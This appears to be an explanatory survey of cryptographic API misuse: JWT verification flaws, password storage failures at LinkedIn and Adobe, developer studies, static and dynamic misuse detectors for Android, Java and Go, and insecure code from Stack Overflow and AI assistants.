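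The Java library pac4j-jwt accepted unsigned tokens inside encrypted ones. Anyone can encrypt a message with a server's public key, so successful decryption doesn't show who wrote it. An attacker could encrypt an unsigned token that named the administrator, and the library would decrypt it and skip the signature check. NCSC Ireland (2026) lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. Three days after disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed that a demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers could automate it (GCVE, *CVE-2026-29000*, 2026). RFC 8725 had warned in 2020 that some libraries failed to check the signature inside an encrypted token.

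The table adds two related Authlib faults to the cases above:

| Advisory | Library | What the library did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Authlib | Accepted header fields marked as critical that it did not understand |
| January 2026 | Hono | Took the algorithm from the header if the key named none |
| March 2026 | Authlib | Accepted unsigned tokens |
| March 2026 | pac4j-jwt | Accepted unsigned tokens inside encrypted ones |
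| June 2026 | Authlib | Took the verification key from the header if the caller supplied none |

OSV's *GHSA-9ggr-2464-2j32* (2025) describes the fault with critical fields, which differs from both of McLean's flaws. The fault in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-287* (2026) is worse than letting the sender choose the algorithm, because attackers can sign a token with their own private key and enclose the matching public key. A handful of advisories can't show whether such faults are becoming more or less common, and Authlib's may partly reflect closer scrutiny. But the advisories do show that published warnings and a formal standard have not kept the old flaws out of current libraries.

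### Algorithm agility and fixed versions

The header names an algorithm so that developers can switch algorithms without inventing a new token format. RFC 8725 requires this ability, called algorithm agility, because any algorithm may weaken. WEP lacked it, so manufacturers could not replace its checksum on their own.

Algorithm agility also gives attackers more algorithms to choose from. A verifier has to refuse every algorithm that its own server doesn't use, including those it supports only for other people's tokens, so each added algorithm is another one it might wrongly accept.

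PASETO, a token format that Scott Arciszewski published in 2018, removes most of the choice of algorithms. A token starts with a version and a purpose, such as "v4.public", and each combination has one fixed set of algorithms. Version 4 uses Ed25519 to sign "v4.public" tokens, and XChaCha20 with a keyed hash to encrypt "v4.local" tokens under a shared key. No version allows unsigned tokens. If someone breaks an algorithm, the designers can publish a new version, and developers replace the entire old version.

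PASETO still depends on libraries keeping different types of key separate. An Ed25519 public key and a "v4.local" secret are both 32 bytes long, so a careless library could confuse them, much as JWT libraries confused RS256 public keys with HS256 secrets. The specification therefore requires implementations to treat each key as belonging to one version and purpose. Accepting old versions of PASETO can also create a vulnerability, similar to the one in Samsung's phones, which still used an obsolete key format when an attacker requested it.

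McLean's key IDs let developers change algorithms without letting the sender choose one. Suppose a server is moving from RS256 to Ed25519, and its tokens last an hour. It adds key-2, marked for Ed25519, to its trusted keys and signs all new tokens with it. An hour after issuing the last RS256 token, it deletes key-1, the RS256 key. A sender can't use either key with a different algorithm at any point during the change.

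The IETF's revision moves partly towards fixed choices by recommending names that specify an algorithm completely, such as "Ed25519", over "EdDSA", which covers more than one curve. But it keeps the `alg` header, so a library could still trust that header.

A company that issues and checks its own tokens loses very little by using fixed versions, because it can update both sides together. The case for agility is stronger when thousands of independent services accept tokens from one login provider, since they can't all change on the same day. Those services already download the provider's public keys, so the provider could state the algorithm with each key. If the standard required this, a library like Hono would not need to fall back on the token's header.

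## Password storage with the wrong primitive

A server that checks passwords has to store something to compare them with. Many developers have stored a fast hash of the password or an encrypted copy of it. Fast hashes work well for checking files, and encryption for data that someone must read again, but neither protects passwords for long after a thief copies the database.

### Guessing offline

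A thief who has the password database can get around any limit on login attempts by hashing "123456", "password" and millions of other guesses on their own computer, then looking for each result among the stolen hashes. This works even if the hash function is perfect, because most passwords are easy to guess, and recovering an input from its digest is hard only if the input is hard to guess.

One defence is a salt, a random value that the server generates for each user, mixes into the password before hashing and stores next to the hash. The salt doesn't need to be secret. It gives users with the same password different hashes, so the thief has to hash each guess separately for each account instead of hashing it once and comparing the result with every account.

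The other defence is a deliberately slow hash. PBKDF2 repeats an ordinary hash thousands of times, and bcrypt repeats its main step 2ᶜ times, where c is its cost setting. Attackers can offset some of the slowdown by running many guesses in parallel on graphics cards. scrypt and Argon2 are therefore memory-hard, meaning that each guess also needs a lot of memory. If a guess needs 19 MiB, a card with 24 GB can hold only about 1,300 guesses at once.

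Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card, can compute about 50 billion SHA-1 hashes a second but only about 6,000 bcrypt hashes at cost 10. Its successor, the RTX 5090, is about 1.5 times as fast. There are 36⁸, or 2.8 trillion, eight-character passwords made of lowercase letters and digits. The table gives the time one RTX 4090 would need to try them all against one account, and to try a million common passwords against 117 million accounts.

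| Storage | Every eight-character password, one account | A million common passwords, 117 million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 without salts | 56 seconds | 20 microseconds, plus time to look up the results |
| SHA-1 with salts | 56 seconds | 39 minutes |
| bcrypt at cost 10 with salts | 15 years | 620 years |

Salts make no difference to an attack on one account, and even bcrypt can't protect a very weak password. An attacker can try a million common passwords against a single bcrypt hash in less than three minutes.

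### LinkedIn's unsalted hashes

In June 2012 a list of password hashes from the business network LinkedIn appeared on a cracking forum. Bitdefender's *6.5 Million LinkedIn Hashed Passwords Exposed. Change Your Login Credentials Now!* reported 6,458,020 SHA-1 hashes, with no usernames or email addresses. According to Krebs on Security (2016), forum members identified the source because so many of the cracked passwords contained some form of "linkedin".

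LinkedIn reset those 6.5 million passwords but only advised its other users to change theirs. In May 2016 a seller calling himself Peace offered a much larger set from the same breach for five bitcoins, then about $2,200. According to *LinkedIn confirms 2012 hack exposed 117M user passwords* (2016), the company believed his claim to have 117 million email addresses and passwords, so anyone who had ignored the 2012 advice had kept a stolen password for four years.

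Published totals for the LinkedIn breach vary because they count different things. TechRadar's *Millions of LinkedIn passwords put up for sale following 2012 hack* reported that the seller claimed to have 167 million accounts, 117 million of them with both an email address and a hashed password. The breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned's *LinkedIn Data Breach* page lists 164 million email addresses. It also confirms that LinkedIn used SHA-1 without salts and reports that people cracked the vast majority of the hashes within days of the data's release.

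### Adobe and ECB mode

A login server only has to check whether two passwords match, so it never needs to recover the original. If it stores encrypted passwords, anyone who steals the key can read them all, however strong they are.

Adobe, whose user database was stolen in 2013, made this worse by choosing electronic codebook (ECB) mode. ECB encrypts each block separately under the same key, with no IV, so identical plaintext blocks always produce identical ciphertext blocks. Adobe used Triple DES, which has eight-byte blocks. In the invented example below, two hexadecimal digits represent each ciphertext block, and the second block contains the rest of the password and some padding.

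| Password | First block | Second block | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunshine | 8F | 51 | good weather |
| sunshine | 8F | 51 | not rain |
| sunshine1 | 8F | 3D | the usual plus a number |
| football1 | A2 | 3D | sport |

The thief sees every column except the first. The first two users share a password, the third user's password starts with the same eight characters, and the last two passwords end the same way. The hints suggest that the shared password is "sunshine", which would also reveal most of the third user's password.

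Adobe's database had the same faults. Adobe stored users' password hints unencrypted, and some hints gave the password itself, such as "pwd is 123456" (Azuki, *Passwords, user models, and Adobe's mistake*). Because every account used the same key, one such hint revealed the password of everyone with the same ciphertext. Dissent (2013), in *Adobe breach even bigger than we knew*, cites a count of 1.9 million users whose password was "123456". Researchers also identified passwords by comparing the file with earlier breaches. None of this required the key, so a stronger cipher in the same mode would not have prevented it.

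Adobe told Krebs on Security (2013) that it had notified more than 38 million users, a figure that covered only active accounts. The leaked file had 152,982,479 entries, according to *Analyzing the Adobe leaked passwords*.

CBC with a random IV would have hidden which users shared a password. But anyone with the key could still have decrypted every password, and the hints would still have helped attackers guess the passwords of individual accounts.

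### Students who were not asked

LinkedIn and Adobe were large companies with experienced engineers, so ignorance alone seems an unlikely explanation. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn a working day to program the registration page of a social network in Java. They told ten of the students to store the passwords securely. They told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks and didn't mention security.

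All ten students in the second group stored the passwords in plain text or failed to store them at all. Seven of the ten who had been told to store them securely hashed them. One student who used plain text despite the instructions said he did so because he was lazy. The researchers scored each solution out of seven for its hash function, iterations and salt, and regarded six points as industry best practice. Four students scored six, and none earned the seventh point, which required a memory-hard hash.

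Half of each group used Spring, a framework with a ready-made password hashing function, and the other half used one that left them to implement hashing themselves. Three of the four best solutions came from students who used Spring's function, though one of those three couldn't explain hashing or salting correctly. All five students who had Spring but no security instruction could explain hashing well in the interviews, but none of them hashed the passwords. The function helped students who looked for it, but Spring didn't apply it automatically.

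Some students thought secure storage meant requiring long passwords. One saw no reason to hash passwords because she assumed users would connect over HTTPS, which protects a password only on its way to the server. Another thought MD5 with a complicated salt was "pretty secure", although a salt doesn't slow MD5 down.

The team later added 20 students. According to *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, 14 of the 20 students who had a security instruction attempted secure storage. Two of the 20 without one attempted it, and both gave up and submitted insecure code. Of the 28 students who had not produced a secure solution, 15 said that they would have done so for a real employer.

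### Freelancers and company developers

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested that claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. They posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. They called a solution secure if it used any hash at all, even unsalted MD5. The last column below shows the number of solutions that scored at least six points.

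| Freelancers | Used any hash in their first submission | Scored at least six |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for secure storage | 13 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Not asked | 4 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Asking had a clear benefit, but the sample is too small to show how large it was. The researchers estimate that asking multiplied the odds of a hashed first submission by 6.5, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 37.

Eighteen freelancers submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, and the supposed client then asked them for secure storage. Twelve added a hash, but only four of the new solutions scored six. One freelancer asked for €20 more, and another replied that it was "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 ten minutes later.

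The freelancers also made mistakes that the students hadn't. Eight used Base64, which turns "password" into "cGFzc3dvcmQ=" but, as with JSON Web Tokens, keeps nothing secret. One of them claimed it was "very tough to decrypt". Six others used reversible encryption, and almost all of their keys included the name of the website. Many used "hashing" and "encryption" as synonyms, and one who said he had hashed the passwords had encrypted them.

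A later study repeated the experiment with developers employed by companies in Germany. According to *On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students* (2020), these developers did better than the students and freelancers, but asking for security made a significant difference in every group. The comparison between employed developers and freelancers is less reliable than the effect of asking within each group, because the employed developers knew they were taking part in research, while the freelancers thought they had an ordinary job.

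None of these studies reproduces normal work in a company. The students knew that no real user's data was at risk, and several expected that in a company, a supervisor or security expert would insist on secure code. The freelancers had a small, short job from a client they didn't know. The results therefore describe what one developer writes before anyone reviews it, and companies that review code carefully probably release less code that stores passwords in plain text than these figures suggest.

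The artificial setting may matter less than critics would expect, though. The team repeated the freelancer study, this time openly as research, and Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) report in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* that hiding the purpose had made no significant difference. The freelancers' results also undermined the students' excuse, since most freelancers who believed they had a real client and weren't asked for security did not provide it.

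### Current guidance

In 2025 NIST replaced its password rules with revision 4 of SP 800-63B, *Authentication and Authenticator Management*. The revision requires a salt and a suitable password hashing scheme but doesn't mandate a specific algorithm. It also forbids storing password hints that people can see without logging in, which would have ruled out Adobe's hints if they had been visible on the login page.

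OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes web security advice, recommends Argon2id as its first choice. Argon2id is a variant of the algorithm that won an international password hashing competition in 2015. According to the reference page *Argon2id*, developers can set its running time, memory and parallelism separately. OWASP recommends bcrypt only for older systems that can't use Argon2 or scrypt, with a work factor of at least 10. For systems that must use algorithms approved by the US government, it recommends PBKDF2 with 600,000 iterations of HMAC-SHA-256.

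Those numbers have to rise as hardware gets faster. In 2017 the Bonn researchers gave full marks for 10,000 iterations of PBKDF2, the minimum in NIST's draft at the time. A developer who used that minimum and never raised it would now be far below OWASP's figure.

bcrypt also has a usage condition of its own. It ignores everything after the first 72 bytes of its input without reporting an error, as WorkOS warns, so two long passphrases with the same beginning can be interchangeable. Some developers work around this by hashing the password with another function first. But some versions of bcrypt stop reading at a zero byte, and about one raw digest in 256 starts with one. All the passwords with such digests would look empty to bcrypt, and any of them would open any of those accounts.

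The IETF is drafting rules for servers that use SASL, a framework for logging in to services such as email. The August 2026 draft, *Password Storage*, forbids login methods that require the server to store passwords with reversible encryption, MD5 or a fast hash such as SHA-256. It also recommends a pepper, a secret value that the server adds to each password before hashing. If the server keeps the pepper outside the database, someone who steals only the database can't test password guesses.

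Regulators can penalize insecure storage even if no thief has exploited it. In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million for inadvertently storing some users' passwords in plain text on its internal systems. The commission said the passwords had not been available to anyone outside Meta. The fine also covered Meta's failure to notify the commission properly.

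## How common misuse is in Android, Java and Go code

Researchers scan thousands of programs to measure how much misuse ends up in finished software, because experiments with a few dozen programmers can't show this. They use misuse detectors, which search code, or monitor it as it runs, for calls that break usage conditions. The best-known scan, published in 2013, found at least one mistake in 88% of the Android apps it covered. Detectors find many real faults, but the 88% figure doesn't reliably indicate how many apps an attacker could exploit.

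### Tracing a key back to its source

Most detectors use static analysis, which means that they examine a program without running it. Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, describe CryptoLint, the detector behind the 88%. To look for hard-coded keys, it starts at each call that creates a key and works backwards. Suppose an app encrypts the phone's location with this code, in simplified Java:

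```
1  secret = "k3y-f0r-my-app!!"
2  raw = secret.getBytes()
3  key = new SecretKeySpec(raw, "AES")
4  cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES")
5  cipher.init(ENCRYPT_MODE, key)
6  result = cipher.doFinal(location)
```

CryptoLint starts at line 3 and keeps a list of the values whose origin it doesn't know yet:

| Line | What the line does | Values still to trace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Makes a key from `raw` | `raw` |
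| 2 | Computes `raw` from `secret` | `secret` |
| 1 | Sets `secret` to a fixed text | None |

The list is now empty and the key depends only on constants, so CryptoLint reports it as hard-coded. Anyone who downloads the app can extract the key and decrypt the location. If line 1 had generated random bytes instead, CryptoLint would have reported nothing.

One function often creates the key and another uses it, so CryptoLint first maps which functions can call which. The map includes some paths that the program never takes, and these can cause false alarms. CryptoLint analyzes the compiled app, so it doesn't need the source code.

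Line 4 breaks another rule. It names AES but no mode of operation, and Android's default was ECB, the mode that exposed Adobe's passwords.

### Six rules and 11,748 apps

Egele and colleagues downloaded 145,095 apps from Google Play in the summer of 2012. They set aside those that didn't use cryptography or used it only through 11 common libraries, which left 15,134. CryptoLint finished analyzing 11,748 of them, and most of the others exceeded a 30-minute time limit. It found that 10,327 apps broke at least one of six rules:

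| Rule | Apps that broke it | Share of 11,748 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't encrypt in ECB mode | 7,656 | 65% |
| Don't use a constant key | 3,644 | 31% |
| Don't use a constant IV in CBC mode | 1,932 | 16% |
| Use at least 1,000 iterations to turn a password into a key | 1,636 | 14% |
| Don't start the secure random number generator from a constant | 1,629 | 14% |
| Don't use a constant salt to turn a password into a key | 1,574 | 13% |

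In 5,656 apps, the developer named only a cipher, as in line 4 above, and got ECB by default. ECB was the only fault CryptoLint found in 3,033 apps, so a safer default would probably have cleared many of them.

The 10,327 apps are 88% of those CryptoLint analyzed but only 7% of those the researchers downloaded. Most of the other downloaded apps had no cryptography of their own to misuse, though they could still be insecure.

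Some of the faults were serious. One game with at least 50 million installations encrypted its players' social network traffic with a constant key. CryptoLint found the key, and Egele and colleagues used it to decrypt recorded traffic. A bookmark manager with at least a million installations stored users' Google passwords encrypted with a constant key.

The developer of one password manager with public source code kept revising its encryption but still got it wrong. The first version encrypted passwords in ECB mode with two random bytes in front. A later version switched to CBC but used a constant IV, so two identical passwords had a one in 65,536 chance of producing the same ciphertext. After two years of development, the app generated random IVs, but with Java's ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one.

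### Misuse inherited from libraries

A developer who adds an advertising or payment library to an app also adds any misuse in that library. Muslukhov, Boshmaf and Beznosov (2018), in *Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications*, built a detector called BinSight to measure how often this happens. BinSight checks calls against CryptoLint's six rules and uses each call's package name to work out whether it belongs to a library. Some developers scramble these names to hinder reverse engineering, but in a sample from 2016 only 2.5% of the calls came from packages with fully scrambled names.

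Muslukhov and colleagues began with most of the apps from the 2013 study and found 249 libraries that Egele and colleagues had not excluded. In 70% of the apps that BinSight flagged, all the violations of the six rules were in libraries, not in the developers' own code.

By 2016 libraries accounted for an even larger share. Among 95,775 apps that used cryptography, libraries made 91% of the cryptographic calls and were the only source of misuse in 89.5% of the flagged apps. Of the 638 libraries identified, 507 broke at least one rule.

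BinSight flagged 50,015 apps only because they included one of the 507 libraries, Google's Play SDK, which contained a constant key and IV. Apps use the SDK for purchases and logins. Muslukhov and colleagues examined it by hand and found that it used encryption only to make part of its own code harder to read. The key protected no user data, so making it constant harmed nobody. Leaving out these apps reduces the share of flagged apps from 92% to about 40%.

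The two research teams also judged Google's advertising library differently. It encrypted the phone's location with a constant key before sending it, which Egele and colleagues gave as an example of misuse. Muslukhov and colleagues found that the library sent the encrypted location over HTTPS, so an eavesdropper gained nothing from knowing the key. The library still broke the rule, but HTTPS gave the data a second layer of protection that CryptoLint didn't check for.

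The Play SDK also distorts the trend from 2012 to 2016. Among apps to which each rule applied, the share using ECB fell from 77% to 30%, while the share using constant keys rose from 70% to 93% and the share using constant IVs rose from 32% to 96%. The SDK was absent from the 2012 apps and broke exactly the two rules whose violation rates rose, so it probably explains much of the increase.

### Counting apps or counting calls

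BinSight found that about 28% of calls broke a rule, both in 2012 and in 2016. This is compatible with more than 90% of apps having at least one bad call, because an app with more calls has more chances to fail. If every call independently had a 28% chance of breaking a rule, the chance that an app with n calls contained at least one violation would be 1 − 0.72ⁿ:

| Calls in the app | Chance of at least one violation |
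|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 9 | 95% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

The 2016 apps averaged about nine calls each. The formula gives 95% for nine calls, close to the 92.4% of apps that BinSight flagged. The match is partly luck, because many apps contain the same libraries and so their calls aren't independent. Still, an increase in the share of flagged apps from one survey to the next may only mean that apps have grown.

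### Rules for correct use

CryptoLint and CryptoGuard, a later static detector with 16 rules, both search code for forbidden patterns. The detector CogniCrypt instead checks code against descriptions of correct use, which experts write in a specification language called CrySL, and reports any departure from them. To sign a message in Java, for example, a program must choose a secure algorithm, supply a properly generated key, pass in the message and then call `sign`. If the developer forgets the last call, the program never produces a signature. CogniCrypt reports the missing call, which a search for forbidden patterns would not find.

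Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (*To Fix or Not to Fix*, 2022) ran CogniCrypt on 936 open-source Java programs, written mainly by company employees. CogniCrypt flagged 185 (88.1%) of the 210 programs that used cryptographic APIs. The agreement with the 2013 figure is probably a coincidence, because the rules, tools and programs all differed.

The researchers then checked a random sample of 157 of CogniCrypt's 2,695 reports by hand. They couldn't understand 31. Of the other 126, they judged 93 (74%) to be correct. Earlier evaluators had put the share at 85% to 94%, but some of them assumed the rules were right and checked only the error types easiest to verify. Wickert and colleagues traced 17 false alarms to the rules themselves. One rule misspelled OAEP, a padding scheme for RSA encryption, as "OEAP", so CogniCrypt reported the correct spelling as an error.

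Even correct reports often described code that nobody would change. For example, a machine learning library used the broken hash MD5 only to detect whether an array had changed while a program ran. Nine of the 126 reports were about code like this, with no security purpose. Another 22 were about secrets stored as Java strings, which a program can't erase from memory on demand. Some of those developers had no easy alternative because another interface supplied the secret as a string. Thirteen reports were about deliberate misuse in test code, and eight were about loops that might run zero times and so skip a required call. Together, these groups could account for up to 52 of the 93 correct reports.

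### Severity and developers' replies

Wickert and colleagues rated 1,153 of the 2,695 reports (43%) as high severity, 643 as medium and 334 as low, and left about a fifth unrated. They considered whether an attacker could exploit the fault remotely, how difficult that would be, and whether the attacker would gain directly from it. Insecurely generated keys accounted for 691 of the high-severity reports. Outdated versions of SSL and TLS were also common, appearing in 61 of the 210 programs.

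These ratings depend on the type of misuse, not on what the code protects. A broken hash function counts as high severity even in a program that uses it to spot changed files. In the hand-checked sample, nearly a quarter of the reports about hash functions were about uses with no security purpose, so 43% is probably too high.

The researchers reported 55 violations to the programs' maintainers without giving their own opinion of whether each one mattered. They received 22 answers:

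| Maintainers' answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Fixed it | 1 |
| Saw no need to act | 15 |
| Gave no final decision | 5 |
| Asked the researchers for a fix, which would have changed the program's interface | 1 |

Some maintainers said they used MD5 to generate test data or that customers never received the affected component. Others said they ignored misuse in libraries they depended on, which is a much weaker reason because misuse in a library can expose users just as easily. Maintainers also have an interest in dismissing reports that would mean more work, so their answers alone don't prove that the violations were harmless. But the answers are consistent with much of what the researchers had found by hand.

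Published vulnerabilities also help show which faults matter, because somebody considered each one worth reporting. David Lazar and colleagues sorted cryptographic vulnerabilities published between January 2011 and May 2014 into application misuse and library bugs. According to Muslukhov and colleagues, Lazar's team attributed 83% to application developers misusing cryptographic APIs. This is good evidence that misuse causes more separate vulnerabilities than library bugs do, but weaker evidence about total harm, because a single bug in a popular library can affect thousands of programs.

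### Watching apps run

A static detector can raise an alarm about code that never runs. CRYLOGGER, which Piccolboni and colleagues published in 2021, avoids this by recording what an app does as it runs. They modified Java's cryptographic library to log the details of each call, including the algorithm, the key, the IV and the number of iterations. After the app has run, a separate program checks the log against 26 rules. This keeps the checks from slowing the app down, and the researchers can add a rule without changing the logger.

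Researchers ran CRYLOGGER on 1,780 of the most popular Android apps, collected in autumn 2019. They used a program called Monkey to tap and type at random in each app, which was usually enough to trigger its cryptographic calls. The results confirmed earlier findings from static tools, including one from a CryptoGuard scan that 86% of Android apps used broken hash functions. The researchers reported the problems to 306 developers of apps and libraries, but only ten replied.

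They also compared the two approaches on 150 apps, and CRYLOGGER and CryptoGuard each found misuse that the other missed. They reverse-engineered the apps and showed that, for some rules, many of CryptoGuard's alarms came from insecure code that could never run. CryptoGuard also misses real faults because it stops following some paths early so that it can finish large programs. CRYLOGGER misses any call that Monkey doesn't trigger, such as one behind a login screen. Its logs can confirm that an app called MD5, but not whether the call protected anything.

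### Misuse that detectors miss

The false alarms make misuse look more common than it is, but detectors also miss real misuse. In 2022 Amit Seal Ami and colleagues tested them with MASC, a program that rewrites known misuse in equivalent forms. Some tools that recognized a request for the outdated cipher "DES" missed the same request written as "des". Detector designers objected that their tools could not be expected to recognize more contorted variants, such as "DE$S" followed by an instruction to delete the dollar sign, because developers were unlikely to write them.

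Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025), in *From base cases to backdoors*, looked for such code in 20,508 Android apps, most of them for controlling smart devices. They collected 140,431 pieces of code that either selected a cipher or checked a server's certificate. They grouped these by complexity, drew samples from the whole range and examined 5,704 by hand. About half of all the cipher selections simply named the algorithm, as the tools expect. Others were as strange as anything MASC produces. One of them, in simplified form, works like this:

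```
t = "AES/GCM/NoPadding"
mode = shift(t[4], -2) + t[5] + shift(t[6], -11)
cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES/" + mode + "/NoPadding")
```

Olaiya and Nadkarni found 858 instances of code that changes "AES/GCM/NoPadding" to "AES/ECB/NoPadding" by shifting letters. The code moves G back two places in the alphabet to E, keeps C, and moves M back 11 places to B. A reviewer who skims the code sees only GCM. In 15 other cases, the app stored the name of an insecure mode in encrypted or otherwise disguised form and recovered it just before use.

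They interpret much of this code as an attempt to get past detectors and reviewers, and reported 161 apps to Google as possible backdoors. But intent is hard to establish from a compiled app. Muslukhov and colleagues had noted that Android developers commonly encrypt text in their programs to hinder reverse engineering. The many copies of one odd expression may also come from a few shared libraries. Whatever the motive, a detector that can't work out the final value will miss the misuse. CRYLOGGER's method should catch it if the code runs, because it records the value that reaches the cryptographic library.

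Olaiya and Nadkarni wrote small test apps containing insecure versions of the 23 most basic forms they had found, and ran six popular detectors on them. At least one tool detected the misuse in each of five forms. For six more, the tools gave only partial or misdirected warnings, and no tool could handle the remaining 12. The five detected forms account for about two-thirds of the 59,002 pieces of real code that the 23 forms represent. Neither the share of forms nor the share of code shows how often the tools miss real misuse, because developers can also use most of these forms to select a secure cipher. The researchers didn't test whether attackers could exploit the misuse they found.

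### Four detectors on the same Go projects

Different detectors can produce different survey results even when they apply the same rules. BinSight flagged 94.5% of the 2012 apps, compared with CryptoLint's 88%. The two tools probably analyzed some code differently. Muslukhov and colleagues instead attribute the difference to 768 duplicates they removed and a similar number of files that had since been lost, but the duplicates could explain it only if nearly all of them had been free of misuse.

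Andersson and Monperrus (2026) measured such differences directly in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*. Much internet infrastructure, including Kubernetes, is written in Go. The researchers ran four detectors on 328 Go projects, chosen because they were popular, well maintained and relied on cryptography for their main function. They sorted the tools' rules into 14 types of misuse.

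| | CodeQL | Gopher | Gosec | Snyk Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of misuse covered | 5 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Total alerts | 256 | 1,266 | 4,196 | 1,755 |
| Alerts about weak random numbers | 14 | 0 | 2,517 | 17 |
| Share of the 328 projects flagged | 28% | 50% | 85% | 93% |

CodeQL reported misuse in 28% of these projects, and Snyk Code reported it in 93%. Crashes explain part of the differences between tools, since CodeQL failed on 27 projects and Gopher on 75, but different definitions of misuse explain more. For example, Gosec reports uses of Go's ordinary random number generator by matching function names, whereas CodeQL checks whether the numbers reach a cryptographic function.

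Andersson and Monperrus call all 7,473 alerts misuses, but they checked only small samples by hand. The alerts point to 6,152 distinct places in the code, and all four tools agreed on 1.3% of them.

The researchers suggest combining tools, because alerts raised by several tools seem more reliable. All five sampled alerts about secure connections that all four tools raised were correct, while three of five that only Gosec raised were false. These samples are very small, and agreement doesn't show that a fault matters. For example, the other three tools all flagged five short keys that Gopher missed, but four were in mock or example code.

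### Language models as detectors

Andersson and Monperrus also summarize three 2024 studies that compared language models with static detectors on Java code. The models recognized more kinds of misuse but raised more false alarms. One study tested GPT-4o-mini and another ChatGPT, and models have improved so much since then that those error rates are a poor guide to current ones. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, found repeated ARIA nonces in wolfSSL, which is written by a specialist company, but this one success doesn't show how many faults the model missed or how many false alarms it raised.

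Olaiya and Nadkarni propose using a language model to simplify contorted code so that an ordinary detector can check it. The model would only have to reduce the expression above to "AES/ECB/NoPadding". They haven't tested the idea, but for expressions like this one a researcher could easily check the model's answer by running the code.

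## Insecure code copied from Stack Overflow or written by AI assistants

Developers who don't know how to call a cryptographic function usually look for an example. For years they were likely to find one on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Many now ask an AI assistant to write the code instead. In experiments, both sources helped people produce working programs, but many of those programs were insecure.

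### Working code and secure code

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *You Get Where You're Looking For*, compared Stack Overflow with other sources in a controlled experiment. They gave 54 Android developers, most of them students, four programming tasks with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow, and a third only two books. A fourth could use the books and anything on the web. The researchers made sure every source contained a secure solution to every task, and their instructions didn't mention security.

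Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) reported these results in a later magazine article. The group sizes follow from the published percentages.

| Information source | Developers | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 13 | 35 of 52 | 18 | 51% |
| Books | 14 | 37 of 56 | 27 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 13 | 21 of 52 | 18 | 86% |
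| Free choice | 14 | 29 of 56 | 19 | 66% |

The Stack Overflow and official documentation groups each produced 18 secure solutions. The documentation looks much better in the last column because the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 solutions that worked but were insecure, compared with three from the documentation group. The documentation group more often had no working solution. Outside an experiment, a developer without one would keep searching. The free-choice group opened more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow, but often pasted in a Stack Overflow snippet as time ran out.

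Only one of the four tasks involved a cryptographic usage condition. It asked developers to switch a connection to HTTPS when the server's certificate had the wrong name, and the easy but insecure fix was to accept any name. The other tasks concerned password storage on the phone, access by other apps, and unnecessary permissions, so the experiment is better evidence about Android security in general than about cryptography. The 14 professional programmers finished slightly more tasks than the other participants, but their working solutions were about as likely to be insecure.

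### Matching snippets to apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, looked for Stack Overflow code in 1,305,820 Android apps from Google Play. They did the following:

1. Extract the code from every Android post and keep the snippets that call a security library. This left 4,019.
2. Have two reviewers label 1,360 snippets from answers as secure or insecure, and train a classifier on those labels to judge the rest. This gave 1,161 insecure snippets.
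3. Turn each snippet into a graph that records which operations depend on the results of others.
4. Search the apps for code with a matching graph.

The graph helps because developers often rename variables when they paste code. If a snippet turns a fixed string into bytes and the bytes into an AES key, the graph links those steps in the same order whatever the variables are called.

Fischer and colleagues found security-related snippets in 15.4% of the apps. Of those apps, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet, which is about 197,000 apps, or 15% of the total. The reviewers labeled snippets fairly leniently. For example, they accepted SHA-1 and snippets that left the choice of algorithm to the developer. They rejected constant keys, ECB mode and code that trusted every certificate.

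The 97.9% is much higher than the 29% of snippets that were insecure, possibly because an app with several snippets has more chances to include an insecure one. A few very popular insecure snippets could also account for most of the matches. If a widely used library contained one of them, every app with that library would count, as with the constant key in Google's Play SDK.

A match shows that two pieces of code have the same structure, but not who copied from whom. The person who answered the question may have taken the code from an existing app, or both programmers may have followed the same tutorial. Two people can also write the same short call independently, because there are few ways to request an AES cipher in Java. Comparing dates would rule out some of these explanations. Shared oddities, such as the example.com placeholder that many app developers left unchanged in their settings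 files, are better evidence of copying. Matching can miss code that a developer has rewritten heavily, and it can't show whether the app ever runs the matched code.

Even so, much of the matching code likely came from Stack Overflow. Acar and colleagues watched developers paste snippets from the site, and some developers whom Fahl's team interviewed about broken certificate checks had used forum code.

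In 2019 Fischer and other researchers tested a modified version of Stack Overflow that showed warnings and safer suggestions beside insecure answers. They reported that the advice helped developers choose stronger cryptography. Developers see the advice before they copy anything, and they don't have to read the official documentation.

### How often language models misuse cryptography

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam et al., 2026) summarizes earlier research on AI assistants. In 2022, researchers found security flaws in about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions. Later experiments with programmers had conflicting results on whether assistants made their code less secure. In 2024, Mousavi's team found misuse in about 70% of the programs ChatGPT wrote for Java security tasks.

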